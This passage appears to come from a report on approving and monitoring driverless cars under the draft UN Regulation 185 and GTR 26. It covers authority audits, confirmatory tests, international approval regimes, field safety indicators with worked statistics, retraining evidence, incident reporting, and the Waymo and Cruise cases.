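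The draft regulation's definitions also affect what a manufacturer has to show. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) includes the minutes of a meeting in May 2026 at which an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Delegates replied that the draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether the change would require a car to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further. Under the existing wording, a car has to cope with a deer on the road, but the duty to avoid unreasonable risk protects the people nearby, not the deer. If animals became road users, the manufacturer would presumably also have to argue that the risk to the deer was reasonable.

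### How the authority checks it

Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March 2026 that they depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the company's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The GTR sets no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The authority therefore has to audit the company, assess its safety case, and run some tests of its own.

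The audit of the management system examines the company's safety policy, division of responsibilities, staff training and channels for reporting problems. Its depth depends on the wording of the guidance. Two proposals from July 2026, both listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would weaken the audit. One would replace the expectation that the company actively develops its staff's competence through structured training with a check that it has training plans and maintains them. The other would no longer call for "effective communication channels", only for channels to exist.

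The change makes audits easier and more uniform, since anyone can verify that a plan exists. But Uber had a phone policy before the Tempe crash, and an auditor who checked only that it existed would have found nothing wrong. Asking for the log of violations and the supervisors' response would have taken little longer.

In confirmatory tests, the authority checks selected claims for itself. According to a European Commission paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the assessor's choice of scenarios depends on the system, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor may also consider the safety concept and the manufacturer's claims. The tests can take place in simulation if the tools can represent the scenario. All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles* describes a planned mix of audits, simulation, test-track trials and driving in real traffic.

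The regulation doesn't always connect its requirements to these checks. In September 2026, the British delegation listed requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the regulation's assessment section. Until the forum settles this, two careful authorities could check different things and both believe they had followed the rules.

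### What the draft guidance says about "enough"

A guidance and interpretation document is meant to reduce such differences. It explains the requirements, gives examples of suitable evidence, and covers how to structure a safety case and approach confirmatory tests, but it adds no obligations. The latest version is dated 18 September 2026 and follows a July meeting that dealt with nearly 60 requests for changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum will consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for several weeks before its official guidance is adopted.

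GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises a proposed text under which the manufacturer chooses how to determine and apply the central standard, that of a competent and careful driver, and explains its method, taking national differences into account. It may combine several approaches, and the text doesn't presume any of them to be better. A British proposal in the same document names two kinds, comparison with a reference driver and approaches based on behaviour.

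The choice of reference driver can change the verdict. In the earlier example of the child between parked vans, an attentive driver stops in time from 30 km/h. A new taxi that recognises the child in half a second would stop after about 9 metres, so it would do better than this reference driver.

A behaviour-based approach might instead require the car to slow down wherever parked vans could hide a child. The new taxi fails this if it passes every row of vans at 30 km/h. The older taxi, which needed 1.5 seconds to recognise the child, could pass by slowing to 26 km/h, since braking at 7 m/s² would then stop it within the 15 metres available:

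7.2 × 1.5 + 7.2² / (2 × 7) ≈ 14.5 metres

Either approach is defensible, but a manufacturer could try both and submit only the one its car passes. An authority can guard against this by asking the manufacturer when it chose its approach and what the other one would have shown.

### A night taxi before the authority

Suppose the manufacturer from the night-driving example applies for approval under Regulation 185 once the regulation is in force. In its safety case, the manufacturer claims timely detection in at least 499 of 500 encounters, but only on lit streets, and does not resolve a doubt about people lying on the road.

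The auditors start with the company. They ask for the record of the nine late detections that led the team to exclude unlit streets, and check who received it and how long the company took to change the ODD. If the record had never left the network team, the problem would lie in the management system, and other test results might have gone unreported too.

The assessors then read the argument and notice that the doubt about detecting people lying on the road is acceptable only if the camera and the lidar fail independently. They ask the company for every case in which both sensors missed the same object. The company can't satisfy this request by showing that the camera performs better on average.

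For the confirmatory tests, the assessors choose scenarios that target the weakest claims. One uses a street where the lamps go out halfway along, to test whether the car recognises that it is leaving its ODD. Another uses a dummy in a dark coat, lying on the road in a position the manufacturer didn't use. They decide against simulation for the dummy test because the manufacturer's documents list dark clothing at night as a limitation of its tools.

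Suppose the car handles all 20 track runs correctly. By the zero-event rule, this result excludes only failure rates above about 14%, roughly 70 times the claimed limit of one in 500, so it can't confirm the claim. It shows only that the car behaved as predicted in the safety case in situations the manufacturer hadn't chosen, which makes the rest of the evidence more credible.

If instead the car drives on at full speed after the lamps go out, one run is enough to refute the claim that it recognises unlit streets. The 1,500 clean encounters on lit streets don't offset this failure, because none of them tested for it. The authority has good grounds to refuse. The manufacturer could repair the fault, or limit the ODD to streets where the city reports lamp failures to the car, and submit a revised case.

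### Separate guidance on AI in vehicles

UN experts are also drafting guidance on artificial intelligence in vehicles. It has a wider scope than Regulation 185 and covers, for example, a function that prevents unwanted acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The text is still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs lists proposed amendments that show which questions remain open.

One amendment would make the depth of the checks depend on the danger. The developer would consider the risk ratings from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, how independently the system acts, and how much it adapts. Another amendment would introduce the nine properties of data in ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence of datasets, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. This would give authorities a common checklist, although the independence of datasets is far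 easier to check than completeness.

A third amendment separates human oversight from controllability. Oversight means that a person can monitor, understand and override the system. Controllability means that something outside the AI system, such as a safety monitor, a second model or an automatic fallback, can influence its behaviour to prevent harm. In a driverless taxi, most protection in the last second before a collision has to come from these technical measures. The authority would then need evidence about the monitor as well as the network, including how many real pedestrians the monitor wrongly rejects.

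In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further with an AI management system. Authorities would regulate how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, and controls changes, without devising special tests for each AI product. One aim is to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would spare authorities much repeated work, but a retrained network can have weaknesses that the old one lacked. A good process makes such weaknesses less likely to reach the road, but someone still has to look for them in each retrained network.

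Systems in which one model does the whole driving task are even harder to assess. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that these systems react flexibly and need fewer detailed maps. It also said that outsiders can see little of how they decide and have trouble reproducing their behaviour or finding the cause of an accident. Japan suggested identifying the issues first, then discussing possible special requirements before amending the rules. Regulation 185 will therefore probably start without requirements specific to such systems.

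### Who can refuse a driverless car

The table compares the decision before a driverless car goes into service.

| Market | Who decides | Standard | Evidence seen beforehand | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A national approval authority, which can use a technical service | No more overall risk than manual driving in comparable services and situations, plus detailed technical requirements | Manufacturer's documents, management-system audit and tests | Yes |
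| United Kingdom | The transport secretary, in addition to vehicle approval | Able to drive itself safely and legally | Depends on rules still in preparation | Yes |
| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Existing vehicle standards, none specific to automated driving | No safety case required | No general power before sale |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles | The department is satisfied that the cars are safe on public roads | Application and test information | Yes |
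| China | The industry ministry | A national rule based on the draft GTR, with more detail | Depends on the final national rule | Yes |

The EU has a specific regulation for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text covers vehicles that carry people or goods in a predefined area, vehicles that run between fixed points, and automated valet parking. The manufacturer submits its acceptance criteria, its chosen scenarios and a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The approval authority, or a technical service (a testing organisation that works for the authority), then assesses the system.

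The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". Judged by total deaths, the invented taxi fleet from earlier does not pose an unreasonable risk, since it kills fewer people than human drivers do. But the word "situations" could also support a case-by-case comparison, in which the child between the vans would count against the fleet. Regulation 185 supports the case-by-case reading more clearly, because it refers to a competent and careful driver.

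In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers, regulators, lawyers and the public need common notions of safety and risk to communicate efficiently. An applicant in the EU should therefore state which notions its argument uses. Guidance from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, includes a 2024 interpretation document with an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria. A later addendum, JRC (2025), covers the ODD and the tests that the approval authority runs itself.

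An EU type approval doesn't settle where the vehicle may operate, because member states keep the right to regulate local traffic and transport services. A second decision also makes good technical sense. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023) notes that some parts of a safety case, such as a safety review of the route, depend on the location. For example, a network approved for city streets may still do badly at a junction where a mural shows life-size people.

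Britain divides the decision differently. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Gardner expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical standard at the approval stage, and Britain to add its own authorisation and operator licensing. In July 2026 the government still had to write the detailed rules.

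In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards, and no agency approves a car before sale. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A car without a steering wheel or another part that a standard requires needs an exemption, which NHTSA can refuse, but a driverless car with ordinary controls can avoid this step. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes the agency's study of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs. Those standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so they barely cover whether a network recognises pedestrians.

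Adopting GTR 26 wouldn't necessarily change who decides whether a safety case is complete. The suppliers' association MEMA (2026) cites a precedent from December 2024, when NHTSA adopted performance concepts from an earlier GTR but kept self-certification. GTR 26's drafters allowed for this by replacing a reference to the approval authority with the word "assessment". A future American rule could require a company to have a safety case without requiring any official to accept it before sale.

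For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include new chapters on safety cases, safety management and validation. A year-long public consultation opened on 31 July 2026. Companies may ignore the guidance, but one that did would have to explain why after a serious accident. California is stricter because a company needs a state permit before it runs driverless cars on public roads. The department that issues it must be satisfied that the cars are safe, but the law gives no figure for how safe they must be, so officials face the same judgement as a European authority.

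In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN working party that the country's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. These would give Chinese officials more to check directly and leave manufacturers less room to argue for their own approach.

### Can authorities judge what developers tell them?

Critics of the safety-case approach doubt that officials can recognise when a developer's claims are misleading. HORIBA MIRA expected in 2023 that a regulator would receive a report on the safety case, because the full case may be too large to scrutinise. The regulator would then depend on a summary by the company seeking approval, which could easily omit a weakness like the one SMIRK had with the construction worker.

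Suppliers make the information problem worse. The UK has examined whether a company could obtain approval for a driving system on its own and then sell it to several carmakers. One strong audit could replace many repeated ones. But according to the British paper, the requirements are hard to divide, the parties might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear.

Under mutual recognition, other countries accept the approving authority's decision, so its assessment matters more. At the January meeting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle. The British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. This is efficient, and not every small country could employ experts in neural networks. But one weak assessment can let a vehicle into many markets,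 and a manufacturer has some reason to apply where it expects the least scrutiny.

Authorities could instead require every car to pass a fixed test. This needs less expertise, treats all companies alike and gives the public a result it can understand. It would also remove much of the argument about what "competent" means.

However, a car can pass a fixed test and still perform much worse on the road. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected the official emissions test and turned on full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer of a learned function could get a misleading pass without intending to cheat. If its engineers know the 30 test scenarios and keep training until the car passes, the network may learn those scenarios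 without getting better at driving.

A short test is also weak when nobody games it. A car that fails in 3% of relevant scenarios would pass 30 random ones with a probability of:

0.97³⁰ ≈ 40%

The rules change slowly. The group that maintains Regulation 185 and GTR 26 has until January 2029 to deliver its next drafts. If a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads before then, as electric scooters once did, a fixed list of scenarios written today could easily lack it until the next drafts. The AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, supported the draft GTR's focus on performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

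These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but a few could still serve as a minimum. A car that hits a clearly visible child on a dry road in daylight should fail, however good its safety case is. Such a test can reject an obviously bad car even if every developer has trained its system to pass.

Above that minimum, access matters more than matching the developer's expertise. Any reader with the detailed figures and some arithmetic could see SMIRK's weakness. An authority could demand the network's errors for each type of pedestrian and condition, the raw images behind them, and the right to choose tests from the manufacturer's list.

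Suppose a manufacturer reports that its car passed 10,000 simulated scenarios, but 5% of the results are wrong. If the authority picks 60 at random and runs them again, the chance that it finds at least one wrong result is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A small team could do the 60 reruns in a few days, and the manufacturer could prepare for them only by making all its results accurate. But the reruns are much better at detecting false reports than at detecting cases the manufacturer overlooked. If the manufacturer's list has no case of a person lying on the road, all 60 reruns can pass, and the authority will discover the gap only if someone there thinks to ask about it.

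## Reopening the decision after release

If neither the manufacturer nor the authority has thought of a person lying on the road, the first evidence of how the driving function handles one may come from a car in service. A release decision therefore remains provisional. The manufacturer has to keep checking the assumptions behind it, and someone has to have the power to reverse it.

### Why approval can expire

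The evidence can stop applying even if nobody changes the car. Abrecht and colleagues point out that an ageing sensor alters the data a network receives. Under the earlier assumptions about fog, the network could recognise a sign 80 metres away as long as visibility was at least 350 metres. If scratches reduced the camera's contrast to 80% of its original level, visibility would have to be at least about 510 metres. The safety case would then permit driving in fog too thick for the network to recognise the sign at that distance.

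A growing fleet also meets conditions that testers never saw. If a condition occurs once per 10 million miles, a test programme of 3 million miles has only a 26% chance of meeting it. The invented fleet of 10,000 taxis covers 500 million miles a year, so it would meet the condition about 50 times in its first year.

Roads change, and manufacturers retrain their networks. According to Loba and colleagues, a team making a safety argument claims both that it designed a safe system and that the product will stay safe over future releases. After an accident, a court may examine both claims. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 likewise calls for documents showing that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

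### What field monitoring has to find

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in the field. According to Abrecht and colleagues, manufacturers have to use this monitoring to check whether the estimate of residual risk was correct and to identify new risks as the surroundings change. A manufacturer can check an estimate by counting events. To find new risks, people also have to look at recordings, complaints and accident reports without knowing what they are looking for.

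After release, manufacturers track safety performance indicators (SPIs), a concept from UL 4600. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the manufacturer has reason to doubt the claim.

Loba and colleagues suggest two measures for their automated trucks, which must stop safely when heavy snow begins: the share of snowfall that the truck fails to detect, and the share of minimal risk manoeuvres that end with the truck in a safe state. The second measure covers only manoeuvres that the truck starts, so a truck that never recognises snow could have a perfect success rate. The manufacturer therefore needs both measures, as well as an independent record of the weather, for example from roadside stations, because the truck's own data won't contain the snow it missed.

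A European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators are attractive because near misses are more common than crashes. The Commission's researchers tested several on SHRP2, a dataset of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning that it indicated more danger in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5.

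That score is good for comparing groups of events but much less useful for judging a single event. An indicator this good might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. In a million stretches of driving with 100 crashes, it would flag 80 crashes and about 200,000 harmless stretches. The result also comes from data on human drivers, and an automated car may keep different distances and fail in different ways. If a car drives through a stop sign at an empty junction, neither measure would register the mistake, because there is no vehicle ahead and nothing to collide with.

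### Six missed stop signs

The manufacturer therefore needs an indicator for the stop signs themselves. Suppose a taxi finds them with its camera and with a map. The camera misses one sign in 500, the map lacks one in 200, and the safety case treats the two failures as independent:

1/500 × 1/200 = 1/100,000

The safety case therefore assumes one missed stop sign per 100,000 encounters. The manufacturer starts with 100 taxis, which pass about 200,000 stop signs in the first month. It expects two misses and records six. If the assumption is right, the chance of six or more is:

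1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 1.7%

This doesn't mean that the assumption has a 1.7% chance of being true. To estimate that, the team needs an alternative and its confidence before the count. Six misses are about 13 times as likely if the true rate is three per 100,000 as they are if it is one. A team that was 95% confident in the lower rate should now be much less sure:

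0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 13.3) ≈ 59%

The calculation is somewhat biased against the original claim, because the alternative is the rate that fits the data best. The count is compatible with any rate from about 1.1 to 6.5 misses per 100,000.

A manufacturer that monitors many claims will also get false alarms. If it uses 50 independent indicators, each with a 1.7% chance of a false alarm per month, at least one will go off in 57% of months even if every claim is true. An alarm this strong justifies an investigation and cheap precautions, but it doesn't prove that the taxi is unsafe.

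| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the harm | Operations team, with powers agreed before release | Add no more taxis, and restrict driving where the misses occurred |
| Check the count | Monitoring team | Confirm the six misses and look for others |
| Find the cause | Network team and system safety engineers | Compare the six recordings and recalculate the vehicle's risk |
| Decide | Release board, advised by the independent assessor | Continue, restrict, repair or withdraw the service |
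| Inform | Safety department | Report to the approval authority where the rules require it |

The operations team should be able to act before anyone knows the cause of a problem. The strongest measure is remote termination, a term from a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, which disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order. Switching off a taxi in moving traffic is itself dangerous, so the team would normally let it finish the trip or stop somewhere safe first.

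Six may also be too few. The monitoring team can estimate how many misses it has overlooked by searching in two independent ways. Suppose a comparison with newly updated maps finds six misses, a review of passengers' complaints and recordings finds five, and three appear in both lists. The second search then found half of the misses that the first one found. If it found half of all misses, there were about ten:

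6 × 5 / 3 = 10

Together the two searches found eight signs, so about two remain unknown. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it is too low if both methods tend to overlook the same signs. Still, it shows that a fleet can appear to meet its target because nobody looks hard enough.

Suppose all six original misses were temporary signs at roadworks. About 1,000 of the 200,000 signs were missing from the map, as expected, but the camera missed six of those, or 0.6%, which is three times its usual rate. The map lacks temporary signs because they are new, and the camera has trouble with them because they often stand low or behind equipment. Both figures in the safety case were correct on average, but the assumption that map and camera errors were independent was wrong.

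### Changing the argument

Loba and colleagues divide the life of a safety argument into three phases. In the baselining phase, a company prepares an argument pattern that isn't tied to one vehicle. In the evolution phase, the team adapts it to a particular vehicle and ODD by filling in the blanks, removing parts that don't apply and adding claims that the pattern lacks. Each change produces a new revision. Once the vehicle is in service, the maintenance phase begins, and the company monitors whether the released revision still holds.

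A problem in service can lead to changes at three levels:

| What the investigation finds | What the company changes | Name in the life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The assumed rate was wrong, but the vehicle still meets its acceptance criterion | The assumption and the alarm threshold | Recalibration |
| Camera and map fail together at roadworks | The claims about stop signs, and perhaps the taxi or its ODD | Structural update |
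| The company's standard pattern never asks whether two channels share a cause of failure | The pattern for other and future vehicles | Meta-structural update |

Loba and colleagues expect early commercial service to include individual violations that require only recalibration. This is reasonable because the first thresholds rest partly on guesses. But recalibration is also the cheapest response, and if a manufacturer keeps raising the limit to match its fleet, the limit stops restricting the fleet. SMIRK's tests used a limit of 3% instead of the 1% in the written requirement, with no explanation. To justify a similar change, the taxi's manufacturer would have to recalculate the collision risk at three misses per 100,000 and show that the vehicle still meets its original acceptance criterion.

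They also insist that a vehicle in service should never be without a valid argument. This is hard to achieve literally, because the claim about stop signs loses its support as soon as the team confirms the pattern, while a repair may take weeks. Until the repair is ready, the temporary restriction can keep the taxis away from roadworks, which lets the manufacturer make a narrower claim that its existing evidence still supports. The manufacturer then has to show that the taxis can locate the roadworks.

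New laws, standards and safety measures can also reopen the argument, even if the fleet has had no incidents. Suppose another company shows that a cheap sensor prevents many collisions with people lying on the road. A manufacturer that relied on ALARP would have to ask whether it could still justify leaving the sensor out.

The life cycle describes how to organise these changes but gives no rule for matching the response to the size of a deviation. Loba and colleagues illustrate the life cycle with a small argument about a truck, and leave a full example and the question of who should do the work to a later paper.

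### What survives retraining

Suppose the network team repairs the fault by adding 5,000 images of temporary signs and retraining the network. The cameras, brakes and ODD stay the same, but all the network's adjustable values may have changed, including those that helped it recognise ordinary signs.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion and hazard analysis | Still valid, once the team has added the newly discovered cause |
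| Braking tests | Still valid |
| Label checks on the old training data | Still valid; the 5,000 new images need their own check |
| Sealed verification images | Usable only if the developers haven't trained on them or used the results to make changes |
| Miss rates, position errors and false detections | Repeat |
| Calibration, attack tests and formal proofs | Repeat |
| A monitor that uses the network's internal features | Refit and test again, since those features have changed |
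| Joint misses of camera and lidar | Repeat with the new camera results; the lidar's own results remain valid |
| Distance driven by the old version | Valid only under an assumption about how the versions compare |

The team should first run the old and new networks on the same recordings. Suppose the old one misses 20 of 10,000 signs, the new one misses 15, and only five of those signs are missed by both. The new network then recognises 15 signs that the old one missed, but misses ten that the old one recognised. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so the team hasn't shown that the new network is better. It also has ten new errors to examine. If most of them are children's crossing signs, the update may have made the taxi more dangerous.

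The team then tests whether the update fixed the fault that prompted it. The new network should recognise the signs in the six recordings, but this proves very little if it was trained on those recordings. To show that the camera again misses no more than one unmapped sign in 500, the team needs to test it on about 1,500 different unmapped signs without a miss. These should include temporary signs in the proportion that the taxis will meet. Since the taxis now avoid roadworks, the manufacturer has to record the temporary signs using test cars with drivers.

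The team then repeats the whole-vehicle tests, because a better detector can still cause problems elsewhere in the vehicle. For example, if the new network detects signs earlier but its detections flicker more, the taxi may brake and release the brake several times. The board should consider a staged release only after these tests.

The old version's mileage is the most tempting evidence to reuse. Suppose the old version drove 100 million miles without a serious injury and the new one has driven 2 million, also without one. Let k be the largest factor by which the new version's injury rate could exceed the old one's. The combined record then counts as:

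effective distance = old distance / k + new distance

The zero-event rule gives the highest injury rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

| Assumption about the new version | Effective distance | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than the old one (k = 1) | 102 million miles | 2.9 |
| At most twice as bad (k = 2) | 52 million miles | 5.8 |
| At most ten times as bad (k = 10) | 12 million miles | 25 |
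| No assumption | 2 million miles | 150 |

The choice of k matters far more than the new version's 2 million miles. A manufacturer that adds up the distances assumes that k is 1. Comparing both versions on the same recordings can support a low k for the recorded situations, but it can't rule out a rare situation in which only the new version fails. The manufacturer should therefore state and justify k in the safety case.

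### What the manufacturer has to report

In addition to the manufacturer's own checks, GTR 26 and Regulation 185 provide for reporting to authorities, although the regulation isn't yet in force. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the GTR aims to promote safety over the life of the vehicles through monitoring and reporting. Manufacturers would report certain occurrences soon after they happen and also send periodic reports.

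The drafters had trouble deciding which occurrences are serious enough to report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objected to two thresholds in the January draft. One was an injury that needs "medical attention", which the Alliance said could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. The other was damage that requires towing, since a minor knock to a sensor may leave a modern car undrivable. The Alliance also doubted that a car could reliably detect the arrival of an ambulance. It asked for the same thresholds as in NHTSA's order on crash reports, so that companies wouldn't have to report the same event twice under different rules.

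The complaint about duplication is sound, but a minor collision can still reveal a serious weakness, so an authority that hears only about bad injuries loses information. Neither threshold would have revealed the missed stop signs. In the earlier example, one missed sign in 10,000 ended in a collision. At three misses per 100,000 encounters, the taxis would pass about 333 million stop signs for each collision. The full fleet of 10,000 taxis would take about 17 months to pass that many, while the indicator revealed the problem after one month with 100 taxis. Periodic reports of such indicators could give an authority a much earlier warning, provided it asks how the manufacturer counts misses.

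Official guidance on the reports is still developing. A status paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs treats several topics as settled, including templates for short-term and periodic reports, indicators, and confidentiality. Work continued on examples of cars operating outside their ODD and on turning reported events into new test scenarios. This last task matters a great deal for learned functions. If one company's taxis miss temporary signs, other companies should test for this too, but they can do so only if the authority gives them enough detail.

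Small changes in wording could also affect what gets reported to authorities. A maintenance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would replace the example of fitted hardware that doesn't meet safety specifications with the example of a repair that doesn't follow the manufacturer's instructions. The new example would not cover a workshop that follows every instruction but fits a windscreen that slightly distorts the camera's view, though the manufacturer might still have to report this on other grounds. A cybersecurity proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would instead broaden the example of a compromised safety-relevant control unit to include any identified threat to one.

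Reporting helps only if someone acts on it. A European Commission proposal of April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, clarifies how monitoring should lead to reports, analysis, system updates and further improvement. It also removes the word "expected" from the description to avoid implying an obligation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal would amend the older UN rule on automated lane keeping to give approval authorities 14 days to upload information about remedial action to a shared database. Because countries recognise one another's approvals, an authority that didn't assess a car could otherwise be slow to learn that the car needs a repair.

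The rules may also be unclear about when a repair needs a new decision. The Alliance complained that the January draft didn't explain how a manufacturer should handle changes to the ODD after certification. Excluding roadworks makes the taxi's task easier, so a quick notification might be enough. Adding them back after retraining extends the claim, so the authority has good reason to see the new evidence first.

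### A recall and a suspension

Either the company or the authority can reopen the decision. Waymo issued a recall because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses. The assumption that failed was that the cars would stop for such a bus and remain stopped. Waymo's low injury rate couldn't show that this assumption held, because passing a stopped bus usually hurts no one, though it becomes dangerous when a child crosses. Like a missed stop sign, a passed bus may leave no crash report, so someone has to see it happen or search the recordings for it.

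A clean record after a software repair is good evidence that the repair worked only if it covers enough encounters. Suppose a fleet had illegally passed one stopped bus in 200. After the repair, it would need about 600 encounters without a violation to exclude the old rate at 95% confidence, and the true rate could still be only slightly lower than before. To claim at most one violation in 10,000 encounters at the same confidence, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 without a violation. Test tracks and simulation can add evidence sooner, but the manufacturer would have to keep counting the fleet's encounters on the road.

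With Cruise, another robotaxi company, the public authority made the decision when California suspended the company's permits after a crash in October 2023. One crash provides little evidence about a fleet's crash rate, but it can refute a claim about how the cars behave in a particular situation. An authority that had to wait for a statistically significant rise in crashes would leave the public exposed to a known fault.
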